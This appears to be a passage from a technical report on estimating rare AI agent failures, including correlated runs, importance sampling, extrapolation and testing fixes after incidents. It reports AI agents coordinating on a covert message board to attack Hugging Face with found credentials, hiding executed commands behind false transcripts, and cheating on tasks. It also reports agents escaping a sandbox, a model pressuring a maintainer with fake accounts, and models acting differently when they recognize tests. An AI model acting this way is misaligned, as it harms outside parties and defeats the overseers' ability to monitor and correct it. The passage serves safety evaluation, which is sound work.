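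A sensitivity measured on one set of logs may not apply to another. Mohl and colleagues found that their graders' performance varied substantially between tests and between models. In Fiedler's case study, one grader had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. A company that searches its logs before and after a model update should therefore test the grader on transcripts from both versions.

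The interval needs one more adjustment when transcripts are related. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. To get an interval, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time redrawing the grader's error rates and drawing whole papers at random instead of single pairs. The company could likewise draw all of a customer's or server's transcripts together, but only if there are enough customers or servers to draw from.

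### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, so anyone counting failures would naturally have treated each agent as a separate trial.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reconstructs how the agents came into contact. All the agents installed software through the same package store. Some had impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents there. On the evening of July 8, one agent started a message board by creating folders in the store whose names were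 the messages. About 1,200 agents had used it by July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did not decide to do so separately, so we can't treat the 1,200 agents as independent and estimate an attack rate of 58% with a margin of error of less than three percentage points. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make the company's server reveal unrelated data by uploading a malicious dataset. After another agent repeated this and shared the method, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in. Of the 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% took part.

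Such a count contains little information because the runs are correlated. Under the formula for correlated runs, the 1,200 agents would provide about as much information as ten independent ones if the intraclass correlation were 0.1, and about as much as two if it were 0.5. The incident counts as only one event when estimating how often a large launch of agents leads to an attack on an outside company. The 90% figure measures how agents on that board responded once an attack was under way. Those agents were reading the same messages, so the figure might have been very different if the early posts had argued against the attack.

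The misbehavior also spread in other ways. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked for every ExploitGym task. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents METR chose at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. OpenAI also said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, so the contact between them was not unique to this test.

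The way investigators select transcripts can hide this kind of connection or exaggerate it. METR's first set, of about 285 transcripts, came from a search for signs of the intrusion. Nearly every agent in such a set will look like an attacker, so investigators can't use it to estimate what share of agents took part. A later set of 1,196 came from a search for the name of the message board, so it covered agents whether or not they had joined the attack. To check that this set was complete, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which each was written. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the messages. This is a good test of step 2 because the board's record of messages did not depend on the transcript search.

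The transcripts were less reliable than usual because some agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. A model grader found clear signs of this in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases that METR already knew about. All the cases METR saw were small, obvious trials, but a search for harmful commands would miss any command that the transcript doesn't show.

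METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing over six days. The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

When a search finds one case, the investigators should next check other runs that used the same machines, accounts or storage at the time, even if the runs were supposed to be separate. Runs that could have influenced one another count as one trial. For example, the disk-cleaning agent's million transcripts might come from only 50 customers, each with a folder of notes that all of that customer's runs can read and edit. If a bad note caused a hundred deletions at one customer and none at the other 49, the company would have evidence of one failure among 50 customers,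 not of a hundred independent failures in a million runs.

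## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

When a failure is too rare to count in the logs, engineers can run the agent many more times, make the failure more likely and correct for that in the calculation, or extrapolate from tests in which the agent came close to failing. More runs are the simplest choice, but estimating a rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures. That means a million runs at a rate of one in 10,000 and 100 billion runs at one in a billion, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

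Engineers can make the failure more likely by sampling from an altered model, or by restarting the unaltered model from moments when it is already partway to failing. The two methods require different kinds of access.

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| More runs | The model and a realistic environment, or old logs |
| Importance sampling (an altered model) | Usually the model's weights, and the probability of every token it writes |
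| Staged estimation (restarting partway) | Transcripts that can be restored at a chosen point |
| Extrapolation | A number for each test that shows how close the agent came to failing |

Most customers of a commercial model don't have its weights, which rules out importance sampling for them.

### What a very large sample can forecast

OpenAI's deployment simulation, which regenerates responses in real past conversations, is a large-scale example of the first option. Williams and colleagues checked whether it could predict which kinds of misbehavior would become more or less common after a release. They compared it with "challenging prompts", a standard test made of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.

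Over three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%), and the older test, which uses challenging prompts, did so for seven (54%). With so few cases, the exact 95% intervals overlap (64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the older test). In three of its six misses, the older test found no extremist content from either model and so predicted no change.

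Predicting the rate itself was harder. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 turns, close to the forecast of 198. Made-up facts rose from 268 to 322, but the forecast was a drop to 127. The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than the simple assumption for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates those will be.

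OpenAI also registered a prediction that no previously unlisted kind of misbehavior would occur in 0.00286% or more of GPT-5.4's turns (about one in 35,000). An audit of about 700,000 real turns found none.

By the rule of three, 700,000 turns without a case would give an upper bound of about 0.0004%. The registered threshold is nearly seven times higher for two reasons. The researchers assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they wanted 95% confidence for up to ten new behaviors at once. At the threshold, a behavior would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

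The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior that appears ten times. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found one fairly common behavior, calculator hacking, in a simulated release of GPT-5.1. Even if the assumption holds, a behavior just below the threshold would occur about 28,000 times a day in a service with a billion turns a day.

Outside researchers can't use private conversations, so the OpenAI team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior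 most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for the others. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

A behavior must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 public conversations. This rate is close to the registered threshold only by coincidence, because it is calculated for a single appearance.

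Even samples of this size are likely to miss much rarer failures. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample toward misbehavior and then correcting for the bias.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes that correction. The engineers alter the model so that it fails more often, sample from the altered version, and give each run a weight:

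weight = (probability of the run under the original model) ÷ (probability under the altered model)

estimated rate = (sum of the weights of the runs that fail) ÷ (total number of runs)

For example, suppose the disk-cleaning agent is about to name the folder to delete, and an altered version is much more likely than the original to name the backups.

| Folder | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
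|---|---|---|---|
| "cache" | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| "tmp" | 9.8% | 10% | 0.98 |
| "backups" | 0.2% | 40% | 0.005 |

In 100 draws from the altered model, about 40 name the backups. The estimate is 40 × 0.005 ÷ 100, or 0.2%, which is the original model's rate. Plain sampling would take about 33,000 draws to reach the same precision. If the failure really depended on one token, the engineers could read its probability directly, so the method is useful when a failure takes many tokens and can happen in many different ways.

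Grading mistakes distort the estimate more than they do in ordinary sampling. If the grader mislabels one harmless "cache" draw as a deletion, that draw's weight of 1.8, divided by 100 draws, adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, though the true rate is 0.2%. Engineers should therefore read every flagged run that has a large weight.

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure how often small models comply with harmful requests. They found the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then partly removed it while the model wrote, so that the model refused less often. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Tokens written after the switch don't change the importance weight.

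The method needed only 500 samples per request to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. It matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is weakest for the rarest behavior, because the reference rates came from 10,000 plain samples per request. At a rate of one in 10,000, those samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference rate is very uncertain.

The savings also let Angell and colleagues compare many wordings of the same request, which is how they found that rewording can change the rate so much. They had another model reword each request 25 times. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. The first figure is too low to confirm by plain sampling, but plain sampling across the requests supports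 the pattern. In 100 plain samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

### Failures that the altered model neglects

An altered model can make one route to a failure much more common and another rarer. Suppose the original agent loses the backups in 0.2% of runs, half of them by deleting the folder and half by overwriting it. The altered agent deletes the folder in 40% of runs but overwrites it in only 0.01%. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.0025 and each overwrite a weight of 10.

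About 99% of 100-run batches contain no overwrite and give an estimate of about 0.1%, half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single overwrite raises the estimate to about 10%. The average over all batches is correct, but the engineers have only one batch. If it contains no overwrite, all its failures have the same weight, and the engineers can't tell from the batch that their estimate is too low.

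Yang and colleagues tried to limit this effect by training the altered model to produce the event while penalizing large departures from the original. They tested the method on events whose true probability they could calculate, such as a particular token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples on GPT-2 Small to come within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of attempts, while plain sampling would have needed about 92 million. The method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling, even after counting the training.

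The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear, the largest saving was 35-fold if their order was fixed and 11-fold if they could appear in any order. For the most common combinations, the method was less efficient than plain sampling. The search used to train the altered model also needs a hint about what leads to the failure, and a hint that covers only deletions would leave overwrites underexplored.

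*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, which changes generated text piece by piece and favors versions that score higher on the behavior of interest. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no events with a probability below about one in 100,000.

Any method that deliberately causes failures needs precautions. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. For example, an altered agent that deletes backups 40% of the time should run only on an isolated copy of the disks.

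### Why the weights fail on long runs

The weight of a run is the product of one ratio for each token the model wrote. Tool results cancel out as long as the tools respond the same way to both versions of the model. But small differences between the two versions accumulate over a long run.

Suppose the altered model's probability for each chosen token is typically about 5% higher or lower than the original's, and these differences are independent. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about 1.4 after 50 tokens and about 70,000 after 50,000 tokens. Among 1,000 runs of the longer length, the few with the largest weights would determine the estimate, and a new set of runs could give a very different one.

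In Yang and colleagues' tests, performance held steady between 10 and 50 tokens, which is encouraging, but an agent's run is far longer. Angell and colleagues provide a formula for multi-turn conversations, but their experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

A partial remedy is to alter the model only for a short stretch of the run, such as while it writes its cleanup plan, and use the original for the rest. The weight then depends on perhaps a few hundred tokens instead of 50,000. This works only if the engineers know which stretch matters and the failure rarely arises elsewhere.

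### Multiplying rates along the stages of a run

If a failure develops in recognizable stages, engineers can measure each stage separately without altering the model. Suppose an agent deletes a backup folder after mistaking it for a temporary one, then listing it for deletion in its plan, and then skipping a final check. The engineers save every run that completes a stage and have the agent continue from that point many times.

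| Stage | Attempts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, the agent takes the folder for temporary | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| From there, it puts the folder in its plan | 500 | 10 | 1 in 50 |
| From there, it skips the check and deletes the folder | 200 | 10 | 1 in 20 |

rate per run = 1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1 in 100,000

This takes 1,700 attempts, most of which are partial runs. If the successes were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 54%, and it would take about 340,000 complete runs to reach the same precision. Multiplying the rates is valid even when one stage influences the next, because the engineers measure each rate only in runs that completed the previous stage.

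The real uncertainty is larger because the 500 attempts at the second stage start from only ten saved runs. Suppose nine in ten such runs never put the folder in the plan, and the other one in ten leads to it 20% of the time. The average is still 1 in 50, but there is a 35% chance that none of the ten saved runs is the dangerous kind, which would make the estimate zero. Saving more runs at each stage helps more than adding continuations from the same ones.

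Using only the transcript of the incident causes the opposite error. That transcript must be the dangerous kind, so the engineers would measure 20% at the second stage and overestimate the final rate tenfold. The estimate also covers only this route to losing the backups. None of the three rates would include cases where an agent overwrites the folder without mistaking it for a temporary one.

The four-step test that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed applied a version of this idea to agents, but it used starting points that researchers had prepared rather than ones the agents had reached on their own.

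Software can also choose the stages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics. The adapted version pauses many half-written answers at intervals and sorts them into groups. It copies answers in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Every token comes from the original model, so the weights don't involve a product of token ratios, and the estimate is right on average for any choice of groups.

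The choice of groups affects how many samples the method needs. In a test with a small story-writing model and a toxic-story rate of about one in 80,000, the best approach needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. It grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Grouping by toxicity score throughout took more than twice as many samples as plain sampling, because the beginning of a story may give little sign of how it will end.

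This method also works well when investigators broaden their definition of the failure, as they often do after reading more cases. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples, their estimates stayed within about 15% of the reference rate. The estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because its altered model was specialized to the original definition.

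*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by splitting each into a series of larger ones. The models tested had only one to four layers, and the event was a single output token. The best method depended on which kind of error mattered more. The paper's own method did better in two of three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily. For a failure that destroys customers' data, overestimating the rate is usually less harmful than underestimating it.

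### Extrapolating from near misses

Extrapolation can work even when no test produces the failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from each query's probability of producing the behavior, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer was harmless. It then forecasts the highest such probability in a much larger set of queries.

Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability into a score and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

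score = −log(−log p)

log(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives an estimate for the riskiest query in a future set of n queries. As n grows, −log p for that query falls along a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Suppose the engineers measure the chance of deletion on 1,000 differently arranged servers. The table uses natural logarithms and a line on which −log p halves whenever the number of servers increases tenfold.

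| Number of servers | −log p for the riskiest | Chance of deletion on that server |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 0.25% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.5 | 22% |

The agent would almost never fail in the original tests, but among 100,000 servers there would probably be one where it deletes the backups about one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They extended the line to up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had measured. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that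 fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also varied a model's standing instructions and tested whether it would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. However, the model chose between two written options, and its choices may be weak evidence of what it would do as an agent with real tools.

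Measuring p is hard in practice. Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one harmful sentence, because that can be calculated without sampling. An agent can delete backups through thousands of sequences of commands, so no single sentence would represent the risk. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. However, this was a much shorter extrapolation than in the misuse forecasts, since the second set was little more than twice the size of the first.

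Schwarzer and Niekum got less reassuring results when they applied the original forecasting method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models they tested. Some error comes from which prompts happen to be in the evaluation set. The trend can also stop being linear beyond the measured range, or the evaluation set can lack a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the others.

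The proposed solution is to train the model until such forecasts become accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 for a trained agent in a simple simulated world with traps. Such training could help before a release, but it can't be used to estimate the rate of a failure that has already happened, because it changes the model that failed.

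The rarer an input is, the more likely an evaluation is to miss it. If one run in 5,000 receives the false listing that shows the backups folder as empty, an evaluation of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not including it. Extrapolating a line fitted to the ordinary runs could then give a predicted deletion rate near zero, even though the agent deletes the folder nearly every time it receives that listing. Once the engineers know about the listing, they can count how often it occurs in the server logs and measure the agent's response to it separately.

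## Testing a fix when the failure will not repeat

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent deletes the backups on its 10,000th run. The engineers rewrite its instructions, and the next 10,000 runs are clean. Even if the new instructions made no difference, there was about a 50% chance of a clean stretch at least that long. The waits before the first and second failures would come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be the longer one. More generally, for a change that does nothing,

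chance that the second wait is at least r times as long as the first = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

This holds for any low failure rate. The chance falls to 5% when r is 19, so the engineers would need 190,000 runs without a failure to have good evidence that the change helped. At 1,000 runs a night, that would take more than six months.

### How many clean runs a bound requires

Customers may also want to know that the rate is below some limit, such as one deletion in 100,000 runs. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 clean, independent runs. If one failure occurs along the way, the engineers need the number of runs at which one failure or none would have had only a 5% chance:

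(1 + n/100,000) × e^(−n/100,000) = 0.05, so n ≈ 474,000

If two runs fail, the test needs about 630,000 runs in total. At 1,000 runs a night, even a test with no failures takes 300 nights, and the agent has to stay the same throughout.

A useless fix can also pass by luck. If the true failure rate is exactly one in 100,000, the agent has a 5% chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. If a team tests five useless changes, each on 300,000 new runs, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes.

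### Whether the earlier failure still counts

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked what test a program should face after it has failed one and been repaired. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testing had to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor must be shut down). With a uniform prior, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure.

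One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. The argument is that nobody knows how reliable the repaired version is, so it is safest to give it no credit for earlier successes. A developer might argue that the repaired version deserves an easier test because it has one fewer fault.

Littlewood and Wright object that starting afresh also discards unfavorable evidence. An early failure suggests that the developers are not very competent or that the problem is hard, and the repair changes neither. The repair may also have achieved little. If the agent can lose backups in ten equally likely ways, fixing one lowers the rate by only 10%.

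One proposal is to keep the failure in the count. The number of further demands the system must then handle without failing depends on when the failure happened and on what the test has to show.

| First failure on demand | To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with 99% confidence | To show a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
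| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Both requirements start with a test of 4,602 demands without a failure. Under the first, the 99% bound, a failure late in the test makes the next test shorter than the original, because the demands handled before the failure still count as evidence. Under the second, the prediction, the next test is longer after any failure. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because a 99% bound leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate is above the limit, possibly far above it, and only a prediction takes that into account.

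For continuously running software, the same approach gives a simple formula. After j failures in a time t,

chance of no failure in a further time s = (t ÷ (t + s))^(j + 1)

With no failures and s equal to t, the chance is one half. This matches guidance on the website of SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, that software that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again. If one earlier failure still counts, the chance is one in four. The formula uses a uniform prior, so it is pessimistic for software that people have good reason to trust.

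Littlewood and Wright concede that their rules are not cautious enough in assuming that a repair at worst leaves the failure rate unchanged, since a bad repair can introduce a fault more serious than the old one. This matters more for an agent than for a reactor's shutdown program. Retraining adjusts weights throughout the model, and a new line in the prompt can affect every decision, so the old clean runs may be weak evidence about the new agent. A cautious company can count the old failure but none of the old clean runs. For a failure-rate limit of one in 100,000, it would then need about 474,000 new clean runs.

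### Comparing versions where the failure is common

Few companies can wait for that many runs. Comparing the old and new agents in a situation where the old one often fails takes far fewer. If the fault was in the harness, a partly live replay of the recorded run may be enough. If the model was at fault, the engineers can resample both versions from the recorded moment.

Suppose the engineers run 200 short continuations with each agent. The old agent deletes the backups in 30 of its 200, and the new one in none. The old agent's estimated deletion rate is then 15%, and the 95% upper bound on the new agent's rate is 1.5%. If one run in 1,000 reaches that moment, deletions by this route have fallen from about 15 in 100,000 runs to at most about 1.5 in 100,000.

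The calculation assumes that the fix doesn't make the agent reach that moment more often, and it leaves out every other way the same loss could happen. The engineers also have to test the old agent again with the same simulated tools and grader. If the old agent no longer fails in that test, the new agent's perfect score is not evidence that the fix works.

### Newer models at the old decision points

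Anthropic made this kind of comparison by having newer models continue the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. Each model produced only the next turn at three decision points, and up to ten turns at a fourth, where the internal research model had recognized a real company. The table gives the approximate share of continuations in which each model held back.

| Recorded moment | Model in the incident | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
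|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 commits to the malicious upload | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| The research model turns to its target's neighbors | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| The research model recognizes a real company | 5.5% | 0% | 14% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model every time. Opus 5 was less consistent, and did worse than the research model on the research model's own transcript.

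The rise from 23% to 85% probably overstates the improvement. Opus 4.8, an older model than Mythos 5.1, held back about 80% of the time at the same point in the transcript, and several other models did so 53% to 67% of the time. Anthropic was studying this transcript because Mythos 5 had misbehaved in it, so almost any other model was likely to look better. Testing models that never received the fix shows how much of the difference to attribute to the fix. The Opus 4.7 transcript provides stronger evidence on this comparison, because no model except Mythos 5.1 held back more than about half the time.

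Having a new model continue another model's transcript can make the new model look worse or better than it is. It might misbehave only because it copies the pattern of the earlier actions, or because the transcript puts it in a situation it would never have reached by itself. It may also stop because it finds the other model's reasoning unconvincing, though it would have accepted similar reasoning of its own. A single turn also can't show whether a model that holds back will try again later.

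Anthropic therefore thinks it necessary to start the models from scratch in a similar environment. It did this in its reconstructed hacking exercises, and both newer models still took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs. That is far less often than Mythos 5 did, but much more often than Opus 5's perfect score at the upload decision would suggest.

### The same models in a different incident

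The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times in 2026 and found that agents had acted against real people or organizations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it sent a malicious code change to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, had the harness summarize that run up to just before the malicious change. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, then let various models continue from it for up to 50 turns with simulated tools. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both often continued the attack, even in conditions where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. The improvement on Anthropic's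 transcripts did not make either model reliable in this run.

An even newer model, Opus 5.5, did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Recognizing a test can therefore make a model behave better than usual, or more recklessly, as in Anthropic's exercises. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. According to cheema, the company has hardly estimated how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that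 estimate, a lower rate of misbehavior in a newer model could reflect a successful fix, better recognition of tests, or both.

### Looking for the cause in training

A fix is easier to trust if investigators know what caused the failure. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The company ran each model five times in 12 simulated scenarios, and a grader scored the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

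The search found no single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) and in 2.0% late in it. The share should have grown if training had been rewarding this reasoning. A more specific pattern, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest acts because its surroundings were simulated, appeared in about 0.025% of episodes. These were mostly computer tasks in which a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. This pattern resembles the incident, but it also became less common during training.

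Anthropic had more success testing a remedy. It had built training tasks that are impossible to complete and that reward the model only for accepting failure. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and trained it with more of these tasks and other alignment exercises. The resulting version had a mean score of about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Both versions started from the same copy, which had scored about 5.2, so the difference must come from the later training or from chance.

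This is good evidence that such exercises reduce biased reasoning in those scenarios. It is weaker evidence that their absence caused the incident, since a remedy can reduce a problem that its absence did not cause. The comparison also includes only one training run of each kind, and the 60 scores per version come from only 12 scenarios.

Anthropic had an earlier chance to notice the effect. It trained two candidates for Mythos 5, one with early versions of these exercises and one without. The one without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. A difference within the noise on a general test can still matter in rare situations that the test doesn't cover.

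### Fixing only the published incident

After an incident, the easiest test to build is a copy of it, and the easiest fix is one that passes that test. For example, the engineers could tell the disk-cleaning agent never to delete a folder named "backups". The agent would then pass every test that continues the original transcript, but it might still delete "archive-2025" the following week. Retraining a model on the incident can produce an equally narrow fix, which is harder to notice because nobody can read the rule the model has learned.

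Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could study it, but publication adds to the problem because later models may encounter the transcript in their training data and recognize a test based on it.

The usual remedy is to write many variants of the incident and hold some back. Engineers develop the fix on the other variants and test it once on the held-back set, which should preferably be written by people outside the team. For the backup incident, the variants could change the folder names, why the agent misjudges the folders, and how the data is lost. UK AISI built 100 simulated scenarios around its incident, each with its own hacking challenge and an opportunity to attack someone unrelated to the challenge.

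In some variants of the test, the risky action should be the correct one. An agent that never deletes anything would pass every test about backups but be useless for freeing disk space. Anthropic left the early alignment exercises out of Mythos 5 partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, a concern it no longer thinks was justified. Testing only for misbehavior could not have shown whether the exercises had that effect.

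Held-out variants lose their value once they influence the fix. If a change fails on them and engineers use the results to design the next one, they need new variants. Anthropic's test of biased reasoning initially avoided this problem because the company had not been tracking the behavior closely before the investigation, so it could hardly have trained Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 to do well on the test. Anthropic has since made its three simulated scenarios from the incidents a standard part of testing before release. Future scores on them will be harder to interpret if developers adjust models in response.

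### Removing the situation or changing the model

Some fixes prevent the dangerous situation from arising, and engineers can often test them directly, without waiting for a model to misbehave. For example, after closing a network connection, they can try to connect from inside the environment. If even one attempt succeeds, the fix is incomplete.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out several such measures for outside partners who test its models with reduced safeguards. Hacking exercises should have no internet access by default, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, and have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks cover only the routes that somebody thought to try, and OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed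 sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

Closing the connection also leaves the model's tendencies unchanged. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access in the British exercise was deliberate, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Repairing the misconfiguration behind Anthropic's own incidents would not have prevented those actions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. That is a reason to have the barrier whether or not retraining works.

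A monitor that blocks dangerous actions is another kind of barrier, and engineers can test it on the old transcripts. Anthropic found that the monitor in Claude Code's "auto mode" would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and 7% of the research model's. These percentages don't directly measure how much harm the monitor would have prevented, because Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a block, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

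An instruction changes the situation too, but it works only if the model obeys it, so it needs the same evidence as a change to the model. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement may turn out to be false. Even a clear prohibition can fail. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary that Mythos 5 was working from, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations. Instructions about scope would normally be in the prompt, where they might work better than in a summary. Engineers should test them in the place where the agent will read them.

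For a change to the model itself, the most useful evidence comes from comparing the new model with the old one on held-out variants, in runs that start from the beginning. Later experience adds evidence only if the dangerous situation still occurs. If a company closes the network and retrains the model in the same week, a year of clean runs will be evidence that the network stayed closed, but almost no evidence about the retraining, because the new model will never have had the chance to repeat the failure.

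## What a single incident shows, and what it does to a safety claim

The engineers who investigated the deleted backups might claim that the agent deleted the folder, that an out-of-date listing caused the deletion, or that the agent does this about once in 10,000 runs. Each claim needs its own evidence. A rerun without a deletion weakens the claim about the rate far more than the claim that the deletion happened.

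### Whether it happened, why, and how often

Investigators can check whether the agent deleted the folder by looking at records such as the transcript. But some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while another ran. The server's log and the missing files are better evidence because the agent didn't write them.

Outsiders can sometimes establish that an event happened without reproducing it or having any access to the model. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages were gone by then, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*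 (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. But researchers can't tell from an edit history why the agents wrote there or how many other sites they wrote to.

Investigators also have to distinguish what an agent tried to do from what took effect. OpenAI describes a long-running model that, after its commands kept hanging, issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill in its container. The command timed out and never executed. This case should be included in a count of reckless decisions but not in a count of harm done.

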